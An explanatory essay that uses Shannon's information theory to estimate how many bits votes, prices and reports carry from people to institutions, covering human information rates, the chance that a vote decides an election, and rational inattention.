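# Estimating how much information votes, prices and official reports carry from people to decisions

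## What a bandwidth estimate counts and how to make one

People steer governments and economies by voting, signing petitions, buying and selling, and filing reports. A bandwidth estimate treats each of these activities as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and measures how much information it carries from people to the institutions that act for them, in bits per second or bits per year. With these figures, one can compare an election with a market, or either with the pace at which officials and computers make decisions.

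### The quantities

The mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the unit and most of the vocabulary in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a work about telegraphs, telephones and television. Engineers must build a system before they know which message anyone will send, so it has to handle every message in some set. Shannon therefore measured information by the size of that set. He took the logarithm of the size so that two punched cards would hold twice as much information as one.

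A *bit* is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. Suppose a town council asks a resident whether she wants a new library, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. Her reply gives the council 1 bit. A choice among four equally likely answers would give 2 bits and a choice among eight would give 3, because each doubling of the possibilities adds 1 bit.

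Suppose the council knows from earlier surveys that nine residents in ten want the library. A yes from her is expected and carries only 0.15 bits, while a no is surprising and carries 3.32 bits. Weighting each answer by how often it occurs gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This is the *entropy* of the answer, the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred, given how likely each was. In symbols, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. Entropy is zero when the council already knows the answer and highest when all the answers are equally likely.

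*Capacity* is the most information a channel could carry, regardless of what people send through it. For a noiseless ballot, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to fill the ballot in, so the library question has a capacity of 1 bit whether the odds are even or 90 to 10. Shannon's example was a teletype with 32 symbols. Each symbol represents 5 bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. He added that this is a maximum, and that the actual rate depends on the source that feeds the machine.

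*Mutual information* is the number of bits the received message reveals about what the sender knew or wanted. It equals the entropy of what the sender meant, minus the uncertainty that remains after the message arrives. Shannon gave the example of a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. The mutual information is 919 bits a second. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second. Shannon also considered noise so strong that the output is unrelated to the input. Half the digits are still right by chance, but the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin, so the mutual information is zero.

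One fact about a person can also reveal another without anybody sending a message. *Three Applications of Entropy to Gerrymandering* (Guth, Nieh and Weighill, 2020) describes a town hall meeting that is half Democrats and half Republicans, where Democrats tend to sit on the left. The chair can learn everyone's party by asking only the exceptions on each side to raise their hands. If nine people in ten sit on their party's side, knowing where someone sits cuts the uncertainty about their party from 1 bit to 0.47, so the seat carries 0.53 bits of mutual information about the party.

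*Bandwidth*, in the loose sense used in computing, is the amount of information carried per unit of time. *Latency* is the time a change in what people want or know takes to reach the decision. The two vary separately. A van full of ballot papers has high bandwidth and a latency of hours, while a fire alarm has almost no bandwidth and a latency of seconds.

### The steps of an estimate

A hypothetical example shows how much each step can change the result. A town's 10,000 voters decide once a year, on a yes/no ballot, whether to pay a school levy.

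The first step is to name the sender and the receiver. Here the voters send and the council receives. Much published work studies the opposite direction. *The Politics of Attention* (2018), for example, models elections with the voter as the receiver, who sifts news about the candidates' policies and incurs a penalty for each bit he takes in. An estimate of what voters learn about government doesn't directly measure what government learns from voters, though the two are easy to confuse when both are given in bits.

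The next step is to list the possible messages that the receiver can tell apart. The levy ballot has two such messages. If the council also counts blank papers separately, there are three, and the capacity rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. A paragraph that a voter writes in the margin adds nothing if the clerk records only the cross.

How finely the categories are drawn matters just as much. Guth and his co-authors measured how well a Chicago resident's census tract predicts their race. In 2010, knowing the tract removed about 62 per cent of the uncertainty over whether a resident was Black. That figure would rise to 100 per cent if each resident counted as a separate place, and fall to zero if the whole city counted as one. Anyone who reports a number of bits about a population therefore has to say how the population was divided.

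The third step is to choose between capacity, entropy and mutual information.

Capacity is the easiest estimate to obtain because it can be calculated from the ballot paper without knowing anything about the voters. It is an upper limit, so it can support a claim that the town sends the council *no more than* a given amount of information, but not a claim about how much the town does send. For the levy, the capacity is 1 bit per voter.

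Entropy is a better measure for that second question because it discounts what the receiver could have predicted. If the council expects each voter to say yes with probability 0.9, each ballot gives it 0.47 bits on average. Calculating entropy requires knowing the probabilities, which depend on what the receiver already knows, so a council with good polling learns less from the same ballots than a council without any.

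Entropy also measures surprise rather than influence. *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025), a statistical study of the United States Senate, calculates an entropy for each senator and finds that it falls as the senator's votes become more one-sided. A perfectly loyal party member would have an entropy of zero, but their vote would still count in full when the Senate passes a bill.

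Mutual information comes closest to measuring what these estimates are meant to capture, which is how much of what people wanted got through. It is also the hardest to measure, because one has to know the wishes as well as the messages, and secret ballots are designed to keep anyone from matching the two. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a preprint that considers using mutual information to measure whether decisions follow the preferences of the people they affect, warns of large errors where the data cover the possible decisions thinly, past decisions depend on one another, or some preferences go unobserved. Its more serious objection is that mutual information has no sign. A council that always did the opposite of what residents asked would score as high as one that always obeyed. A high figure therefore shows that decisions and wishes are connected, but one has to examine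 the decisions separately to see in which direction.

The right measure depends on the purpose, because estimating a ceiling requires capacity and a claim about responsiveness requires mutual information.

The fourth step is to take out noise and redundancy. Suppose the levy question contains a double negative and one voter in ten ticks the wrong box. If voters are evenly split, each ballot then carries 0.53 bits about what the voter wanted instead of 1 bit. If 90% support the levy, each ballot carries only 0.21 bits, because half of the no votes come from supporters who misread the question.

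Errors also build up when a message passes through several people. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (2019) treats a line of people who tend to copy their neighbour's vote as a chain of noisy channels, and finds that the capacity from one end to the other falls as the noise increases and the chain gets longer. With a one-in-ten error at each step, a yes or no retains at most 0.53 bits after one step, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three. The same calculation applies to a complaint that passes from a resident to a clerk, then to a head of department and then to a minister, if each step has the same error rate.

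Redundancy is repetition that the receiver could have filled in. Shannon proved that the joint entropy of two events equals the sum of their separate entropies only if the events are independent, and is otherwise smaller. Two spouses who always vote alike therefore give the council only as much information as one voter. The 10,000 levy ballots, at 0.47 bits each, carry about 4,700 bits if every voter decides independently, and less if families, parties or newspapers lead people to vote alike. Repetition helps a receiver catch errors, but it doesn't count as new information.

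The next step is to set the time period. The town votes once a year, so at full capacity one voter sends 1 bit a year, or about 0.00000003 bits per second, and the whole town averages one bit roughly every 53 minutes. The familiar remark that a voter sends "3 bits every four years" includes a period, but it is unclear which quantity the 3 refers to.

An average rate doesn't show how long information is delayed. A voter who changes her mind about the levy at some random point in the year waits six months on average before she can tell the council, and adding questions to the ballot would not shorten that wait. Better summarising can also add delay. Shannon noted that nearly ideal coding generally requires a long delay at both ends, because the sender has to gather a long stretch of messages before it can compress them well. A ministry that waits for a full year of returns before writing its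 summary similarly accepts a delay in exchange for a better summary.

The last step is to say whether the count is per person or after aggregation. The town's ballots have a capacity of 10,000 bits before they are counted. The published tally is a single number of yes votes, between 0 and 10,000 if everybody votes, and can carry at most 13.3 bits. If the council looks only at whether the levy passed, it receives at most 1 bit. All three figures are correct for the same vote. People who argue that voters have very little say will tend to quote the smallest, and people who defend elections the largest, so an estimate is of little use without the stage at which the bits were counted.

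### Why file size is the wrong measure

A computer can use far more binary digits to store a person's message than the message has bits of information. A county that scans its ballot papers might store each one as a 1-megabyte file, which is 8 million binary digits. If the paper has a single yes/no question, the voter has sent at most 1 bit, and the rest of the file records how the paper and ink look.

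Shannon's extreme case was a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output has zero entropy however long it runs, because anyone at the other end could build the same machine and compute the same digits. Ordinary writing is only partly predictable. Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50 per cent, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long, which means the structure of the language determines about half of what we write. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.75 bits per character, but by his estimate English carries about 2.4. A 1,000-character letter to a minister, which a computer commonly stores as 8,000 binary digits, therefore contains about 2,400 bits of information, or fewer if one allows for longer patterns such as stock phrases.

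A good code removes excess digits. Shannon took a source that produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A plain code uses two binary digits for every letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 lowers the average to 1.75 digits per letter, which is exactly the entropy of the source, and no code that preserves the message can average less. This is why the size of a well-compressed file is closer to the amount of information in a set of documents than the size of the raw file is.

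The size of a file, even a perfectly compressed one, doesn't measure whether its contents are worth reading. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, from the book edition of Shannon's theory, includes his warning that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. A page of random letters has more entropy than a page of careful testimony of the same length. This isn't a problem for a telephone company, but it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know how well people are steering a government, because they also need some account of which bits bear on the decision.

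### Where the idea came from

The economist Friedrich Hayek described society's communication problem shortly before the bit was introduced as a unit of information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is always scattered among people who each know something about a particular machine, a surplus stock or a half-empty ship, and that whoever does the planning has to get it from them. He thought statistics were inadequate for this because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. He called the price system a kind of "system of telecommunications" that lets people act on changes without learning their causes, but he didn't estimate how much information it transmits.

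After Shannon, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, carried his vocabulary into politics and management. W. Ross Ashby contributed a law about how much variety a regulator needs to keep a varied system under control. The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied the approach to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). According to *The nerves of government*, Politika Peru's page on the book, Deutsch was less interested in the bones and muscles of the body politic than in its nerves, the channels through which it communicates and decides, and he saw government as steering and steering as a matter of communication. In *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, Powell (1985) based a computer model of the United States Congress on Deutsch's account of steering and of the ability to combine items of information into new policies. Stafford Beer did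 something comparable for companies in *Brain of the Firm*, which describes management as an anatomy and a physiology, with levels of control that run from the automatic to the deliberate.

In most of the institutions these writers had in mind, people both sent and received the information. An official who could read only so many reports a day could also make only so many decisions, and the two limits rose and fell roughly together. Software loosens that connection, because a firm whose program approves loans or sets prices can multiply its decisions by adding computers, while the number of voters and the hours in their day stay the same. The question then becomes how much information people give these systems, or the institutions that run them, for each decision the systems make. One short rule ("lend to nobody under eighteen") can govern a million decisions, so a low figure doesn't prove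 that people have lost control. It does suggest that they are steering through general rules and occasional corrections, and one can then ask whether those are good enough.

Nobody appears to have published an accepted figure for how many bits a year the people of a country send to the institutions that act for them. Estimates for the parts come from fields that rarely need a common measure. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) allows each voter at most b bits and studies what a voting rule can do with them, so b is a capacity. The Senate study estimates entropies, and the model of voters' attention uses mutual information. One can't simply add these figures or divide one by another, because some are ceilings and others are averages, and they describe messages that travel in different directions. Anyone who wants a total has to count the same quantity in every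 channel.

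## How fast a person can take in and give out information

Every vote, purchase and report begins with a person deciding what to send, so the speed at which each person can do this limits how much information all the channels can carry together. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known recent estimate of this speed, about 10 bits per second, whether the person is typing, solving a puzzle or memorising a pack of cards. It also estimates that the senses deliver about a billion bits per second, so people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million they receive.

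"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" starts from the parlour game Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen yes/no questions can single out one thing among about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player chose from at most about a million possibilities. That choice carries at most 20 bits and takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less.

### The typist

An advanced typist copying a handwritten manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. Measuring this by file size, at 8 binary digits per character, would give 80 bits per second. Treating each keystroke as a free choice among 26 letters and a space would give about 48.

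Both figures are too high because English is so predictable. Shannon's 1948 estimate of 2.4 bits per character would bring the typist down to 24 bits per second. Zheng and Meister use a later estimate of his, from 1951, of about 1 bit per character:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists seem to rely on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. Meister described the result another way in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. A typist might produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

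The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits the keys and unrelated actions such as yawning. Formally, the rate is a mutual information, I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once an observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a perfect copy, H(A|C) is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke. Typing errors increase this term and lower the rate.

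### Other activities

Zheng and Meister collected measurements from laboratories, memory contests and computer games. These are the main ones:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | A record holder studied digits for 5 minutes and recalled 1,467 | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions | People pressed the key that matched whichever lamp lit up | about 5 |
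| Typing English | 10 keystrokes per second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | A champion took 5.5 seconds to inspect a cube with about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | A champion took 12.74 seconds to inspect a pack with about 2²²⁶ possible orders | 17.7 |
| Reading English | The eye rests for 200 to 250 milliseconds on each group of 7 to 9 letters, at 1 bit per letter | 28 to 45 |
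| Speech in 17 languages | Information per syllable, multiplied by syllables per second | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Most viewers named two of 16 drawings that they saw for half a second | 30 to 50 |

The highest figures are about ten times the lowest, but some of the difference comes from how the information is counted. The 2019 speech study by Coupé and colleagues found that speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable, so all 17 languages come out near 39 bits per second. That figure includes much of the redundancy of language, and the researchers acknowledged that the true rate is lower. A clear spoken presentation in English, at 160 words a minute, comes to 13 bits per second when counted the way Zheng and Meister count typing. The fourfold gap between speech and typing in the table is therefore partly a difference in counting method.

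The reading figure is probably too high as well. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of how language affects perception and thought, reports that adults read non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, this is about 20 bits per second.

The estimated rate for object recognition depends heavily on the experimenter's assumption that viewers chose each name from a repertoire of 1,000 nouns. Each name then carries about 10 bits, so recognizing two objects in half a second gives 40 bits per second. With a repertoire of 4,000 nouns, the same performance would give 48 bits per second. The estimate also covers only a very short burst and leaves out the time it takes to say the names.

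Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable to within a factor of two, but a few look less accurate than that. They list 10 bits per second for a champion at the computer game StarCraft in their table but calculate 16.7 in their appendix. For Tetris, they assume up to 36 possible placements for each piece and 3 to 4 pieces a second, which comes to between 15 and 21 bits per second instead of the 7 they report. These discrepancies matter little to their argument, which concerns a hundred-million-fold gap between what the senses deliver and what people do with it. They matter more to someone multiplying the figure of 10 bits per second by a population, because the total will be off by the same factor. For that purpose, the figure is best read as somewhere between 1 and 100 bits per second.

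It is also closer to a capacity than to a typical rate. Most of the people in these studies were experts, champions, or volunteers trying to go as fast as they could. Zheng and Meister note that people rarely work at that level in ordinary life.

### The older measurements

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits within a few years of Shannon's paper. In 1952 William Hick had volunteers press a matching key whenever one of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes that this implies people gain information at a constant rate however many choices they face. At 5 bits per second, each doubling of the number of lamps adds 1 bit and about a fifth of a second. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953, measuring the choices directly in bits, and found that reaction time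 rose linearly with the number of bits. Later versions gave rates from a few bits per second up to ten.

Hick had treated movement as a constant, so Paul Fitts studied it in 1954. His volunteers moved their forearms as quickly as they could between small target areas. Fitts expressed the difficulty of a movement in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of twice the distance to the target divided by the target's width. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(32/2), or 4 bits, and someone who reaches it in 0.4 seconds is working at 10 bits per second. His practised volunteers managed 10 to 12 bits per second in all four tasks. The method is still in use. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a computer mouse.

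*Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* notes that opinions vary on whether this programme succeeded, and describes a related limit on how finely people can judge. When experimenters showed people one stimulus from a known set and asked which it was, the answers carried about 2.5 bits on average, enough to tell fewer than six categories apart. This limit is per judgement, not per second, so it can't be compared directly with the typist's rate.

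Some mental work is slower than copying. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the processes that select which information gets priority have a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then looked at how accuracy changed as the required rate rose.

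### Is 10 bits per second too low?

Meister argues that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because perception runs at about the same rate when the hands have little to do. The blindfolded cube solver spends almost as long looking at the cube as turning it. If the hands were the limit, looking should take much less time than turning. Impressive memories don't require a high rate either. Zheng and Meister consider an artist who draws a city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter ride. If he placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second.

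They apply the same reasoning to Elon Musk, who has said his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is meant to get around the slowness of communicating through the fingers. They predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom they thank for comments, took a similar view in Scientific American, suggesting that neural engineering may never get past the limit. The evidence doesn't quite establish this because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies and equipment. A faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, though nobody has measured one. Jiang expects implants to help people a good deal at first, especially those with paralysis, and then to be limited by the time a person takes to form and confirm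 an intention.

The main published critique is *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a comment by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski in Nature Neuroscience (2025). As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Someone who walks across a room while talking constantly makes small corrections to stay upright, and the estimate based on typing doesn't count these corrections. Sauerbrei had earlier told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was "airtight", so the two sides disagree less than the comment's title suggests.

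Counting posture as output can give a much larger number. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second, which gives about 465 bits per second. This is a capacity calculation that treats every combination of positions as equally likely. In practice, joints tend to move together and a body is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the true entropy must be a good deal lower, though it could still exceed 10 bits per second.

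The posture example also shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a different action. If each joint had 20 positions instead of 10, the total would rise by 140 bits per second even though nobody moved differently. Zheng and Meister address this by giving the person a task. When someone copies a manuscript, typing a different letter counts as a different action, but striking a key after 91 milliseconds instead of 92 does not. This works well for typing and puzzles, but it ties every rate to a particular task and leaves activities without a right answer, such as dancing, with no clear rate. Even for speech, the figure of 39 bits per second excludes tone of voice and emotion, which a listener may care about more than the words.

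Votes, prices and reports carry only the differences that the receiver records, so the unconscious control of movement adds no information to them. But an organisation that watches people instead of asking them, such as a shop that tracks its customers' movements, can pick up signals that nobody meant to send. The limit of 10 bits per second doesn't apply to those signals.

Jiang accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it differently. A skilled cube solver makes only a few high-level choices a second, such as which learned sequence to use next. Practised movements, the sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube do the rest, and they add to the count only if they change what the solver chooses. On this reading, the figure describes the slowest and most compressed part of a larger system. Similarly, a short message can draw on a great deal that speaker and listener already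 share. This is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measure of how much a person can bring about. But a bandwidth estimate depends on how many separate choices a person can make in a second, and practised skills and shared knowledge don't raise that number.

### Everyone at once

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If all of them were awake and each produced 10 bits per second, the typist's rate, the total would be 82 gigabits per second. A typical American home can download about 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times, so the connections of some 310 homes could carry everyone's deliberate output. Allowing each person eight hours of sleep a day lowers the average total to about 55 gigabits per second. With everyone awake, the total would be 41 gigabits per second at the lamp experiments' rate of 5 bits per second, or about 320 at the speech study's rate of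 39.

This is a rough ceiling on deliberate human input, and the real flow is well below it. Few people, and no infants, work at an expert typist's pace. The total also ignores how often people repeat one another. And people use most of their 10 bits per second for driving, cooking, talking to their families and doing their jobs, rather than for communicating with anyone in authority.

People also have to take in information before they can send back anything useful, and they can't easily do both at once. Zheng and Meister describe conscious thought as strictly serial, and note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Suppose a resident of the town in the earlier example reads a 20,000-word report on the school levy before she votes. At 238 words a minute, she takes in about 100,000 bits over 84 minutes, then sends the council 1 bit when she votes.

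At 10 bits per second, she could have supplied that bit in a tenth of a second. Over a year of 16-hour days, she could produce about 210 million bits, but the levy ballot records only one. The design of the ballot and the time people are willing to give to politics therefore limit what an electorate can tell its government far more than the speed of the human mind does.

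## How much attention citizens give to public decisions

Few residents would read a 20,000-word report before voting on a school levy. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that staying uninformed is rational for most voters, because the effort of learning outweighs the benefit they can expect from their own vote. This idea is now known as *rational ignorance*.

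### The case for staying uninformed

In symbols, a voter gains from learning about an election only if

p × B × q > c

Here p is the probability that her vote decides the result, and B is how much better off she would be under the better candidate. q is how much learning raises her chance of picking that candidate, and c is what she gives up to learn, mostly time. Because the terms on the left are multiplied together, a tiny p can make their product small even when B is very large. Downs thought p was so small in most elections that even a trivial c would exceed that product.

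Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated p for the 2008 US presidential election. Americans choose their president state by state, so a single vote can decide the result only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. They calculated both probabilities from poll-based forecasts a week before the election and multiplied them. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

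Suppose the better candidate would leave a voter $10,000 better off, and a few evenings of reading would raise her chance of picking that candidate from 60 to 80 per cent. The average voter in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, so the reading was worth $10,000 × 0.2 ÷ 60 million, or about three thousandths of a cent. In New Mexico, where a single vote was more likely to decide the result, it was worth two hundredths of a cent. If the average voter values those evenings at $100 in total, the reading costs her about three million times what it is worth.

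No presidential election has ever come down to one vote, so these probabilities depend on a forecasting model. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, found a lower limit that needs much less. Take a simple majority election with n other voters, in which the underdog has probability u of winning. Assume that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. On at least one side of the 50 per cent mark, the possible results then become steadily likelier, or at least no less likely, towards the middle. That side contains about n/2 possible results, with a combined probability of at least u. A tie must be at least as likely as the average result on that side, so

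p ≥ 2u/n

If the losing side in the 10,000-voter levy had a 25 per cent chance of winning, each voter had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of deciding the result.

Some theoretical models give very different estimates of p, the chance that one vote decides an election, because they treat voters as independent tosses of the same biased coin. Ord cites one that sets the bias at exactly 50 per cent, which makes p roughly 1 in √n for n voters. Another uses something like 50.5 per cent and gets 1 in 10^2,659 for an American presidential election. With millions of tosses, the result almost always falls extremely close to the assumed bias, so a shift of half a point makes a tie practically impossible. Real forecasts of the vote share are much less certain. In 1985, one vote settled control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, where about 2.5 million people voted.

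The limit gives voters in safe seats little assurance that their votes will matter. Gelman notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that the chance of a tie in California is much less than one divided by the number of voters there, which is roughly 1 in 20 million. This fits Ord's formula, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

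The reading is worth more to a voter who cares about other people. Suppose the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans. The total stake is then $30 billion, and the reading is worth $30 billion × 0.2 ÷ 60 million, or $100, which equals the cost of her evenings. Adding voters lowers the chance that one vote decides the election but raises the number of people who benefit, so the two effects roughly cancel. Gelman therefore thinks voting can be rational in a close, high-stakes election, although he doesn't believe this calculation is why people vote. The calculation also doesn't apply to someone who would ignore the benefits to strangers.

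Downs recognised that most people would be better off if the electorate were well informed. But everyone in the majority would benefit from the better policies, even those who had learned nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the learning to others. Governments can solve a similar problem with taxes by forcing everyone to pay, but they can't easily force people to be well informed, because people don't agree on what a citizen should know or how to measure it.

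### Time spent and facts learned

The best regular evidence on how Americans spend their days is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers people aged 15 and over. Its table for 2025, *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, has a category for civic obligations and participation. On an average day, one person in a thousand did anything in that category. The average time rounds to 0.00 hours, so it was under 18 seconds a day, or less than two hours a year. People averaged about 7 minutes a day volunteering and 2 hours 37 minutes watching television.

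The civic figure probably misses some activity. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the government shutdown stopped all data collection between 30 September and 11 November 2025. That gap includes the elections of 4 November and the last month of campaigning. The survey also records only a person's main activity, so an hour of political radio on the way to work counts as travel.

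The survey has no separate category for news either. People who follow politics mostly do so while watching television, reading or using a computer, which together took up 3.1 hours of leisure a day. An hour of political news a week, about 5 per cent of that time, is a plausible assumption for a rough estimate, but the survey can't confirm it. It does show that most people have spare hours they could give to politics.

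More news hasn't made the average voter noticeably better informed. Matějka and Tabellini (2021), in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, cite a 2007 Pew Research Center study that found Americans knew no more about public affairs than they had in the late 1980s. The digital revolution made some people much better informed and others less so. In Pew's 2020 survey, two-thirds of Americans said they felt worn out by the amount of news.

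People also learn some kinds of facts much more easily than others. In one set of surveys during the 1992 US presidential campaign, 85 per cent of respondents knew that President Bush had a dog called Millie, but only 15 per cent knew that both he and Bill Clinton supported the death penalty. These figures are old and concern one country, but they illustrate a problem with treating news consumption as political information, which is that a person can follow a campaign closely and learn little that would help her choose.

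Downs expected some of this. He excluded from his calculation the "free" information that people pick up from conversations, the radio or a newspaper in a barber's shop. He also listed reasons why someone might sensibly learn more, such as enjoying politics, expecting a very close election, or wanting to influence other voters or lobby the government. Enjoyment is probably the most common of these, and people who follow politics for enjoyment are more likely to learn about the dog than about the death penalty.

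### Attention as a limited number of bits

Downs explains why people learn little, but says less about how they divide their attention. The economist Christopher Sims used Shannon's mathematics to model this. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2005) described a person who is deciding how much to save but has limited channel capacity, so she cannot take in everything relevant to her decision. Under *rational inattention*, people can miss most of the information even when it is freely available, because they can process only so many bits and have to choose which ones.

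Matějka and Tabellini applied the idea to elections by assuming that voters need effort to reduce their uncertainty. In their model, two candidates choose policies to maximise their chance of winning. A voter starts with an expectation about each policy and then receives a noisy signal of what the candidate has proposed. She can make the signal clearer with more effort. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, each bit of information halves the curve's width. Someone who expects a property tax of 2 per cent, give or take 0.4 points, could narrow the margin to 0.2 points with one bit and to 0.1 with two. She gathers more bits on the policies where a surprise would harm her most.

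The candidates know this, and give more weight to groups that are likely to notice a change. In the model, this favours people with extreme views. Suppose both candidates are expected to propose 5 on a spending scale from 0 to 10, and a voter's loss is the square of the distance between the proposal and her ideal. If a candidate moves to 6, a moderate whose ideal is 5 loses only 1 unit. A voter whose ideal is 9 gains 7 units, because her loss falls from 16 to 9, so she has seven times as much reason to watch for the move.

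Small groups gain because they watch policy more closely. Candidates lose little by neglecting them, so policy tends to be further from what they want, which gives them more reason to watch it. Everybody benefits from a public good such as clean air, but few voters check how much candidates provide because they expect it to be roughly the right amount. In the model, candidates then spend too little on public goods and too much on benefits for particular groups. More detailed news makes this worse by letting people follow their own issue and ignore the rest.

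Downs had similarly concluded that governments hear more from the people who make a product than from the larger number who buy it. A steelworker earns all his income from steel but spends it on hundreds of products, so he has good reason to study a steel tariff and little reason to study a tariff on shoes. Workers and owners in other industries reason the same way.

Survey evidence supports part of the model. Matějka and Tabellini found that Americans with more extreme policy views said they paid more attention to government and politics. But this is a self-reported correlation, and following politics closely could also make people more extreme. In laboratory tests of the theory, Caplin and Dean found that people adjusted their attention to incentives less than its standard version predicts. This casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their direction, because Matějka and Tabellini's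 results hold for almost any model in which each extra unit of attention takes more effort than the last.

The model also avoids Downs's main objection by assuming that voters gather information as if their own vote would decide the election, perhaps from a sense of duty or because they want to tell others how they voted. If they instead used a realistic probability of casting the deciding vote, 1 in 60 million, the effect would be the same as if following the issues took 60 million times more effort. They would then learn almost nothing beyond what reached them without effort. The model is therefore more useful for predicting which issues get attention than how much attention people give overall.

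### Is attention the tightest limit?

A voter who spends one hour a week on politics could handle about 7.5 million bits over four years, at the previous section's estimate of 10 bits per second. Her ballot might carry only a few bits, so it limits how much she can send more than her attention does.

The attention a voter gives to an election affects how much her vote reveals about her interests. If two candidates are equally likely to be better for her and she has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one, her vote carries 0.03 bits of information about which is better. At 80 per cent, it carries 0.28 bits. A few evenings of reading could therefore increase the useful information in her vote nearly tenfold, even though the council still receives a single cross on a ballot paper.

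This calculation concerns her interests, which can differ from what she wants on election day. An uninformed voter who is certain she prefers one candidate still gives the council a full bit about her preference, though she may later regret her vote. Anyone measuring the mutual information between votes and the public has to say whether they mean the public's interests or its preferences.

A large electorate can also choose well when individual voters know little. If 10,000 people independently have a 51 per cent chance of picking the better option, the majority will pick it about 98 per cent of the time, because most of their mistakes cancel out. But mistakes don't cancel out when voters share them. Downs pointed out that even when persuaders' facts are all true, they present only the ones that help their side. A campaign that misleads one voter this way will usually mislead many others.

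### Getting more from little attention

Voters can save effort by relying on shortcuts, such as a candidate's party or an endorsement from a group they trust. Suppose a voter wants to know where a candidate stands on 20 yes/no questions, and the party label predicts each answer correctly nine times in ten. Using the label would raise her score from about 10 correct answers by guessing to about 18, although the label carries only 1 bit when there are two parties. She still wouldn't know which of her answers were wrong.

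Gill (2005), in *An entropy measure of uncertainty in vote choice*, studied a more detailed shortcut, the Contract with America from the 1994 congressional elections. Republican candidates had signed the Contract, which promised votes on ten specific issues within 100 days. Gill measured uncertainty by the entropy of survey answers about where candidates stood. On a seven-point scale, this entropy can be at most 2.8 bits. His results suggest that voters used the Contract to reduce their uncertainty without spending much more time on the candidates.

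However, entropy is an imperfect measure of what respondents knew, because it measures how much they agreed, and they could all be wrong. Gill also found that people who were unsure of a candidate's ideology tended to place it in the middle of the scale. If many people guessed "moderate", entropy would fall even if they knew nothing. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, a study of political ignorance in the United States, argues more generally that shortcuts can't make up for a lack of knowledge and sometimes make its effects worse. It reports widespread ignorance even in the extremely close election of 2000. Choosing a reliable shortcut also takes some knowledge, since a voter has to know what a party stands for before its label can help her.

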